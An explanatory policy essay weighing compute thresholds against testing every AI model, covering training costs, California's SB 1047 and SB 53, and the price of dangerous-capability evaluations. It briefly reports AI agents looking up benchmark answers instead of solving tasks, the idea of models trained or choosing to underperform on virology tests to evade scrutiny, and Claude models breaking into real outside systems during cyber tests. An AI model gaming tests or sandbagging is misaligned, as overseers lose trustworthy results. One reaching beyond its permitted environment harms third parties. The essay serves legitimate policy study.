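# Compute Thresholds or Testing Every AI Model: Costs, Startups and Market Power

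## Two ways to choose which AI models are tested

An AI model that can find software flaws for an engineer can also find them for an attacker. Many abilities of AI models can be used for good or harm in this way, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules that require developers to check some of their models for the ability to do serious harm. These checks take money and skilled people, and there are a great many models, so each law needs a way to choose which ones to check.

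One way is to test only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, on the theory that a model trained with little computation cannot do much, good or bad. The other is to test every model. Measuring computation costs little, but a threshold will let a small, dangerous model through. Testing every model would catch it, if the tests work, but would also make a company of five people pay to test a model that nobody has reason to fear. Which is better depends mostly on what a test costs, how many models there are, and how many dangerous ones a threshold would miss.

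### Training compute and its price

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

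For most language models a short formula comes close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the software works backwards through the model to find the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two thirds of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and about a sixteenth of California's 10^26 threshold. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Thomson* (2026), applying the EU's method, explains that only these active parameters count.

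*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to dollars by dividing the total by the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, which many cloud companies rent out, can do at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format the paper uses. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly rent of $2.74 for completed H100 rentals on October 16, 2026, and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82.

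At 30 to 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 7 to 9.4 million chip-hours. This costs $19–26 million at the price of completed rentals and up to $33 million at the advertised price. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. For most purposes, $20–30 million and $200–300 million are good enough estimates, though a less efficient developer pays more. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilisation of about 21 percent, at which the smaller run would cost about $37 million. For comparison, Meta reported using 6.4 million H100-hours for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which would cost about $18 million at current rents.

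Estimates from 2024 are considerably lower. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, then added 50% for bugs and failed attempts. He assumed a rent of $2 an hour and a number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed. Newer hardware also lowers the cost. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as many operations per second as the H100, and at the $3.68 an hour that SemiAnalysis lists for spring 2026, a 10^25 run at the same utilisation would cost $11–15 million. This matters for the law because companies with less money can reach a threshold fixed in FLOP as chips improve.

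### What a test asks, and what a law requires

Testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to try to find out what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, such as guiding an untrained person through the steps of making a pathogen or breaking into a defended network by itself. They are looking for the most the model can do, so a refusal to help is only weak evidence that it can't. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning the model (training it further) and other enhancements to draw out its full abilities. They also point out that risk depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, as well as on the model's abilities.

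Any such law has two easily confused parts, a trigger that determines which models it covers and a duty that determines what their developers must do. The same trigger of 10^26 FLOP might require developers only to fill in a form, or it might require months of testing and ban release until a regulator agrees.

The first American and European rules show that the trigger for a rule and the duties it imposes can vary separately. President Biden's 2023 executive order had a trigger of 10^26 FLOP and mostly required reporting. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, but the order did not itself compel them to run any tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a trigger ten times lower and imposes heavier duties. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models,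 reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act also places lighter duties on smaller models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model counts as "general-purpose", which brings basic obligations such as documentation.

The complaint that "the threshold is too low" can be about either the measure of danger or the duties it triggers, and the remedy differs. Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties that a regulator can later lift, and that costly duties should wait for a better measure.

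### The designs

Under a compute threshold, a model must be tested once its training compute exceeds a set amount. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model. The threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms without anyone having to define a small firm.

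Compute thresholds are weak because they measure risk indirectly. More compute tends to mean better predictions, better predictions tend to mean more abilities, and more abilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Developers can also shift computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or tries many times. The paper surveys compute rules, including the EU's Act and the revoked American order, and finds none that attaches a duty to computation during use. It still supports keeping compute thresholds as a "useful pre-screen".

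Universal evaluation does away with the inference, because every model is tested and the results decide what happens to it. One problem is the number of models to test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Epoch AI projected only about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its cautious and aggressive scenarios. Both figures leave out the versions that developers make by further training an existing model, and a universal rule would have to say whether each of those is a new model. Another problem is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule based on test results alone cannot require a developer to guard a model against theft during training.

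A company-size test selects models by their developer's revenue or spending rather than by anything about the model itself. American lawmakers have added it to a compute threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its main duties on developers that use extraordinary amounts of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each model they release, while a developer that meets only the compute condition has less to publish. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford to comply, but not to what their models can do. A company with ten employees and no sales could in principle own a dangerous model.

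The two-stage design uses a cheap filter to choose models for testing and restricts a model only on the basis of its test results. Heim and Koessler argue for this design, with compute as the filter, and Pistillo and colleagues call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Other regulators, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, already work this way. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the ecological risk in full only if it does. The EU's AI Act is fairly close to this design, since the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

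Calling the choice "compute or testing" is therefore slightly misleading, because a large model would face much the same tests under a two-stage design as under universal evaluation. The disagreement is about whether enough models below the compute threshold are dangerous to justify testing them all.

### Three kinds of startup

People on every side of this debate argue on behalf of startups, but how a testing rule affects a startup depends on what the company does with models.

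Some startups don't train models but pay for access to another firm's model and build a product around it, such as a tool for accountants. The duty falls on the firm that trained the model, which may pass on the cost by charging more for access. A guide for founders in the National Law Review said SB 53 was unlikely to apply to them directly, but its standards would probably appear in procurement checklists, financing and company sales. A startup without basic safety procedures could therefore lose business even though no law requires it to have them.

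Others take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and fine-tune it for a purpose. The extra compute is usually small. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1 percent of the original training, and *Thomson*, whose models come from further training of existing ones, reports about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. A related model in the same project took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 49 hours on one B200 chip, which costs less than $200 at SemiAnalysis's price. Whether a company like this is covered can depend on whether the original developer's compute counts toward the total. SB 53 adds the compute of later modifications to that of the original training, according to *Developments in Accountable AI*, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. A startup that slightly changes a model already above 10^26 FLOP might therefore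 hold a covered model, depending on how a regulator reads the word "trained". Heim and Koessler would count only the original run, because fine-tuning happens so often that measuring and testing again each time would overwhelm everyone. An objection is that enhancements after training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, according to estimates cited in their paper.

The remaining group trains models from scratch, on budgets that differ enormously. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. It also estimates that reproducing other developers' small models at rental prices would cost from about $16,000 to $1.5 million. Training EngGPT2 took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, far under the EU line. At the other end are MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a year.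 Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, so each company spent about as much on training all its released models as a single 10^25 FLOP run costs now. Companies of this size have reason to care about the EU line, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take roughly the whole yearly research compute budget of either one, or more.

### A simple cost model

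What a rule costs a developer, relative to its means, comes down to four quantities:

burden = (fixed cost + models × cost per test) ÷ budget

The fixed cost covers what a company must do once, however many models it has, such as hiring a lawyer, writing a safety framework and setting up a way to report incidents. "Models" is the number of models the trigger covers, which may be zero. The cost per test is what the developer pays for one full evaluation, and it is zero if the government does the testing at its own expense. The budget is what the company can spend in the same period.

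If two companies have the same duties and the same number of covered models, the one with a tenth of the budget spends ten times as large a share of it on compliance. A safety rule could strengthen the largest developers in this way. A compute threshold prevents this for small firms because none of their models are covered, which removes most of the fixed cost. But a growing firm takes on the entire fixed cost at once, when its first model exceeds the threshold. Under universal evaluation, every developer has a fixed cost and at least one test. This would probably burden fine-tuners most, because they can produce many models with very little money.

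The burden of testing can also look larger or smaller depending on which budget it is compared with. Final training runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, which included OpenAI. Dividing by the price of the final run, the figure people know, therefore overstates the burden four- to tenfold compared with dividing by all research compute. Research compute also excludes salaries, and a separate Epoch AI study of frontier models found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost.

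A second formula takes the public's side of the matter and gives the price of dropping the filter:

price per find = (untested models × cost per test) ÷ missed models found

The untested models are those that the filter now exempts from testing. "Missed models found" are the dangerous ones among them that the tests would catch, so a test that catches only half of the dangerous models doubles the cost of finding each one. If none of the untested models are dangerous, the spending provides only reassurance.

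A government can lower the compute threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP adds relatively few models, most of them strong, so finding each dangerous model should cost less there than at lower thresholds, where models are many and mostly weak. This doesn't hold if developers can give small models the abilities of large ones, for instance through distillation (training them on a stronger model's answers). The formula also leaves out how much finding a dangerous model is worth, which depends on the harm it could do. Several million dollars would be far too much to spend on finding a model that writes slightly better spam, but a small amount for finding one that could help someone start an epidemic.

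## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the startup argument

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, bringing the reporting threshold of 10^26 into American policy. Pistillo and colleagues call the order "the first living example of a compute threshold". It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024, so at first the order applied mainly to models that didn't exist yet.

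Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to have more force than it appears to, because a company that must share its safety test results with the government looks irresponsible if it has none. Before President Trump revoked the order, California's legislature had passed a bill that would have imposed much heavier duties using the same compute threshold.

### What SB 1047 would have required

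State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation at average cloud prices.

Whether the bill's compute condition or its dollar condition was stricter depends on the price of computing. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the dollar condition would have been stricter. If the same run cost $200–300 million, the compute condition would have been stricter. The dollar condition would mostly have protected small companies in later years. The bill adjusted the $100 million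 for inflation but not for better chips, so a small company could not have become covered just because computing got cheaper.

Under the bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company whose fine-tuning did not meet both conditions was not a "developer" and had none of a developer's duties. But the original developer had to take reasonable care over some of the copies that other people modified. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether these included copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This duty could have made large developers warier of releasing open-weight models, which many fine-tuning startups depend on.

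The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the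 cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The bill was close to a two-stage design, since compute and cost selected the models and an assessment determined whether the developer could release them. But the shutdown capability, the protocol and the yearly audit would have applied to every covered model, even those that turned out to be harmless. Most of these requirements carry fixed costs. Only companies that had spent $100 million on a single training run would have faced them, and such companies can presumably pay an auditor.

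A campaign site for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes a version that covered models above 10^26 and "other models with similar capabilities". That last clause would have covered a cheap model that performed like an expensive one, but it isn't in the definition the legislature passed.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and amount of computation, or "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions"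 of a large system.

In Newsom's view, then, the bill could miss dangerous small models and cover harmless large ones. A compute threshold can have both faults at once, but they need different remedies. A state needs some way to find dangerous small models to fix the first, and a way to release harmless large models from their duties after testing to fix the second.

Evaluating "actual risks" could mean that developers should test every model for dangerous capabilities, or that the state should regulate the use of AI wherever a mistake would be serious. Newsom's complaints fit the second reading better. He wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Under that approach, a small model that summarizes patients' records would face rules, and a very large one that writes birthday poems might not.

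Rules on use make sense for hospitals and banks, which a regulator can find and inspect. They help much less against someone who asks a model how to grow a pathogen, since that person won't register the use with anyone. The same model may be able to write birthday poems and give those instructions. It is therefore hard to see how a state could evaluate the actual risks of catastrophic misuse without looking at what the models can do.

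Newsom said that California should act before a catastrophe and that a law should rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not propose testing every model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he also enlisted leading experts to help the state. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). That law kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue condition for its main duties, so Newsom did not choose the alternative his question had raised,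 which was to evaluate "actual risks regardless of these factors".

### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler would answer Newsom's question by using both, starting with compute, because it tracks both capability and the developer's budget, and because a regulator can learn it early and check it from outside. They consider capability tests closer to what regulators care about, but worse than compute as a first filter in most other respects. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, since a slightly different prompt may bring it out. A developer can choose the tests that suit it, or train the model to do badly on them. Checking the results requires much more access to the model than checking a cloud bill does. And when Heim and Koessler wrote, research on testing for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old.

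Some of these objections apply equally to tests in the second stage. If a developer can cheat on a test that decides whether its model gets closer scrutiny, it can also cheat on one that decides whether it may release the model. The filter helps mainly by reducing the number of models a regulator has to examine, so that it can examine each one closely.

A more serious difficulty is that, over time, a compute threshold becomes less able to both catch a given capability and exempt companies with small budgets. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in two and a half years. Chips improve as well. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together these trends would cut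 the price of the capability by a factor of about 23, from $70 million to roughly $3 million. These are past averages and are unlikely to hold exactly. But if they hold even approximately, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold to keep catching the same capability, and would then be regulating companies that can afford a $3 million training run. Leaving the threshold alone or raising it would keep those companies exempt but miss the capability.

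Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from the spring of 2024, uses much the same dilemma to argue against thresholds altogether. It also draws a contrast with American banking law, which regulates banks differently depending on their size. Banks generally want to grow anyway, but AI companies already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Heim and Koessler would reply that more efficient training is ordinary progress, not evasion, and that regulators can update the threshold. That is fair, but it leaves open whether regulators should raise or lower it.

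### The startup argument

About a month after the veto, Transformer published a response to Newsom, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The article defends a two-stage design that uses compute as the filter. For example, the threshold could be somewhere between the compute of GPT-4, then a leading model, and that of its expected successor. It would rise if tests found nothing dangerous in the next generation.

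The article then argues that the alternative would hurt the companies that critics of regulation usually want to protect. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are expensive and slow.
2. Without a compute threshold, developers would have to run them on every new model.
3. Models below a sensible threshold foreseeably don't have the dangerous capabilities in question.
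4. The cost of testing falls hardest on small firms, because only the largest can easily afford it.

Transformer concludes that requiring evaluations of every AI model would be "a death knell for many startups", would entrench the biggest AI companies, and would do little to reduce risk. It concedes that universal evaluation might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, but only by requiring thousands of evaluations of harmless ones too.

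These are two conclusions, and they rest on different premises. The harm to startups follows, if it follows at all, from the first, second and fourth premises. The third supports the claim that the testing would be a waste. If small models turned out to be dangerous quite often, universal evaluation would be just as expensive for a startup, but it might be worth the expense.

### How well the premises hold

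The first premise is empirical, and the argument depends nearly entirely on the price of testing. An imaginary startup might spend $5 million a year and release four models. If a full evaluation costs $10,000, testing all four takes 0.8 percent of the budget, which is a nuisance. If it costs $1 million, testing takes 80 percent, and "death knell" is about right. Transformer gives no price, and "expensive" is too vague to settle the question because test prices vary a great deal with the depth of the test.

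The burden on a startup also depends on how many tests it needs. "Thousands of evaluations" is a reasonable guess if every fine-tuned version counts as a new model. But Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP, which leaves out such versions, was only in the hundreds. Heim and Koessler think that a minor variation may not need its own evaluation if someone has already evaluated the model it comes from. A universal rule could adopt the same exemption. It would then apply mainly to companies that train models from scratch, and most startups that fine-tune would have to do little or no testing. The risk is that somebody fine-tunes a harmless model into a dangerous one, so the rule would need to define "minor".

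The third premise was easier to defend in 2024. Transformer reasoned that the models of the day could offer a would-be bioweapon maker little more than a search engine could, and that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most compute. If the strongest existing models aren't dangerous, weaker ones presumably aren't either, so it makes sense to test only new models that use more compute. But this reasoning holds only until a model above the threshold fails a test, when the question becomes how soon smaller models will be able to do the same. Transformer deliberately sets that question aside, saying that the article is about the first emergence of dangerous capabilities and not about how to handle them in the long term.

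Later evidence, including the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes it harder to call every model below a compute threshold harmless. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that several kinds of harmful campaign need so little compute that current controls would not prevent them. It also finds that lowering the thresholds enough to block those campaigns would catch ordinary work such as transcribing calls and filtering spam. The third premise can therefore be false for some models and still true for the great majority, and a better filter would be most valuable in that situation.

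The fourth premise is less disputed. Pistillo and colleagues, who favor compute thresholds, list sparing small companies among the thresholds' advantages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, warns that startups unable to undergo even a basic audit "might forgo launching products". This worry is plausible but is not a measurement. For the loss of startups to entrench the largest companies, the startups' customers would have to go to those companies rather than to other small firms. Transformer offers no evidence that they would, and the nearest real example is probably Europe's privacy law, which imposed compliance costs on firms of every size.

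The remaining premise, the second, is the weakest of the four. It is true of universal evaluation by definition, but a government without a compute threshold has other options.

A cheap screening test is one possibility. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a language model developer, suggests giving closer scrutiny to models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. Every developer would have to run the benchmarks, but many already do so to advertise their models, and only the top scorers would need the expensive evaluation. Heim and Koessler's worry about cheating applies here. A developer that deliberately scores badly to avoid scrutiny will lose customers, which is some protection, but few customers would notice if a model did badly only on virology. Another problem is that a percentile cutoff would always select the same share of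 models, such as the top 5 percent, whether none of them is dangerous or half of them are.

Transformer considers other filters too, such as the number of users, "demonstrated impact" and the money spent on a model. It rejects them as worse guides to performance than compute, and points out that many are available only after release. This is a good case against counting users but a less convincing one against spending, because the article also relies on the "close correlation between compute and costs" to show that a compute threshold spares small firms. If the two are so closely correlated, spending can't be a much worse filter than compute. In reply to the worry that compute is becoming a poorer guide, the article also suggests covering models that reach a spending level or have capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls this "a bit of a fudge", but the suggestion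 also concedes that compute need not be the only criterion. Somebody would have to run at least a quick test to find out which models have similar capabilities.

The government could also pay for the evaluations by having a public agency run them. Startups would then pay nothing per test, but they would still have to spend staff time, complete paperwork and deal with delays, which could be serious for a company running out of money. Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the expertise, and an agency with a fixed budget and several hundred models to test would soon need a way to choose among them too. Public payment would therefore address most of the complaint about startups but not the complaint about waste.

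### What the critics proposed

It is hard to find a prominent critic who proposed quite what Transformer describes as the critics' solution, "abandoning thresholds entirely, in favour of directly measuring a model's dangerous capabilities". Newsom, Cohere and Hyperdimensional, for example, did not ask for a full evaluation of every model. Newsom asked a question and left it open. Cohere wanted several measures to complement compute, and warned that regulators would be overwhelmed if too many models required a high level of scrutiny, a concern similar to Transformer's. Hyperdimensional wanted to stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, but would have kept reporting requirements for the largest ones and relied on voluntary standards for the rest.

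In an online discussion, one developer of biological-risk tests supported testing every model, arguing that any company wanting to do business in a country should have to submit its models for examination. But the developer proposed a free, automated check, built with public money, that would return a result within minutes. It is doubtful that anyone can build such a check, given how much work the developer reported putting into tests of biology alone. If someone could, the first premise of the startup argument would fail and the rest of the argument would hardly matter.

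The argument is more useful as a challenge to critics than as a description of what they want. Anyone who says that regulators should look at actual risk "regardless" of compute should explain how to choose which models to examine, since examining all of them would be expensive. Cohere and Hyperdimensional each gave some explanation, but Newsom gave none in his message.

Investors in startups have not accepted that a compute threshold protects startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI startups and so has an interest in how lawmakers define them. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* says that many thresholds meant to exempt small developers fail to do so, and its *What Counts as an AI Startup?* says that cost and compute thresholds "fall short in defining startups". The firm prefers thresholds based on revenue, which would treat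 a startup as small if it had raised a few hundred million dollars and spent most of it on one training run but had little revenue. SB 1047 would have treated the same startup as large.

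## What it costs to test one model

The startup argument depends on evaluations being expensive, but their published costs differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The median successful attempt used $168 of computing. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with the steps of making a virus cost $1.9 million. A law that requires "an evaluation" could mean either of these, or something in between.

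### Question sets

The cheapest test is a fixed list of questions whose answers software can mark. Two well-known examples in biology are the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about why an experiment went wrong, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory knowledge more broadly.

Running such a test costs very little. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each question takes 500 tokens and the model uses 5,000 to reason and answer, a thousand questions cost $51. Those lengths are assumptions, but even with ten times as much output, the test would cost about $500.

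Writing the questions costs far more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimates that creating the virology test cost $0.4 million and creating LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. These costs don't recur for each new model, as long as the questions stay useful.

### Agent tasks and simulated networks

In an agent task, the model uses tools such as a browser or a command line to reach a goal over many steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. This cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. None of the nine sets tests for dangerous capabilities, but such tests work similarly enough for these prices to be a guide.

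*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs for seven of those sets. The median costs of testing one agent (a model plus the software that gives it tools) on each set add up to about $790. The highest costs add up to about $7,600, of which $2,829 is for a single set.

Cyber tests cost about as much. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then ten runs on a simulated network called The Last Ones. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. Ten runs would therefore cost about $850, $460 or $12.

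So the running cost depends heavily on how expensive the tested model is to use. This favors startups, because a small model is usually cheap to run and therefore cheap to test.

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, which almost any company that trains models could afford.

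### Getting the best out of a model, and grading it

A model's first score is rarely the best it can do. Testers try other prompts, give it better tools or more time, and may fine-tune it on similar tasks. They call this work elicitation. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and says its results probably understate the models' abilities slightly.

Most of the cost of elicitation is skilled labor. Eight weeks of one specialist's time per model seems a reasonable assumption. At an assumed $5,000 a week, including overheads, that comes to $40,000, about twenty times the usage bill for twelve runs on Zero Energy.

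Grading takes skilled people too. Software can check whether a model has stolen a file from a server, but it can't easily check whether a laboratory protocol would work. Even when scores look objective, someone has to read how the model got them. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help examine their logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems. After paying for the runs, they also found that a data leak in one agent's software had made its results worthless.

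Their logs came to 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 60 working years to read. A model therefore has to do most of the reading, while specialists check what it flags. The figure of four weeks of specialist time for this checking, or $20,000, is again an assumption.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and work on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic,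 Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers this comparable to the price of a good question set. It also says most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants another model is easy.

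However, that would not produce a separate result for each model, because participants could switch between models freely, so the trial measured the effect of having all of them. To find out what one startup's model adds, researchers would need a separate group that used only that model. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. At the average cost per participant, a group that size would cost $930,000, though adding one to a trial would cost less if most of the trial's cost is fixed.

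A trial also takes too long to run before each release. METR says that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. It proposes holding about two trials a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable. Meanwhile, companies would release models based on the cheaper tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial went badly. This could work for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

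### Building and containing a test

AISI's team spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If five specialists worked on it full-time, at the same assumed $5,000 a week each, the labor cost about $550,000. That is roughly $180,000 for each of the three OpenAI models, compared with a running cost of a few thousand dollars. Spread over 500 models, it would be $1,100 each.

The startup argument leaves out that universal evaluation spreads the cost of building a test over more models, which lowers the cost per model. Companies can also share the cost privately. For example, SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, offers dozens of ready-made networks through its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

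Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain useful for much longer, and METR says that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months. Anyone testing the strongest models must therefore keep paying for harder tests. This is much less of a problem for smaller models, because the regulator mainly wants to know whether a small model can now do what a dangerous large one could. Zero Energy no longer distinguishes between the best models, but it would still be a good test for a startup's model. Tests built for earlier frontier models could be reused to screen everyone else's models at little extra cost, provided the solutions haven't leaked into the training data.

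The cost of containment is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. It then scanned 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

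A leading laboratory can afford to clean up after such a mistake, but a startup that runs a hacking test on a few rented servers might never notice it had made one. Startups therefore have a reason to use a specialist's facilities, though this may not prevent the mistake, since an outside evaluation partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases.

Giving outside testers access to a model also carries risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that even ordinary access through an interface can let someone extract training data or distill the model. A startup whose only asset is one model has good reason to worry about this, though a company that publishes its weights anyway has little.

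### What the cheap tests miss

Cheap tests, such as question sets, can lead a regulator to think a model is more dangerous than it is. METR reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in a laboratory trial, access to models of that generation did not significantly help beginners.

But the trial did not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues, which pools all the tasks, estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared beginners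 with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems at a computer and reports that AI helped substantially. The two results are compatible because someone can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it.

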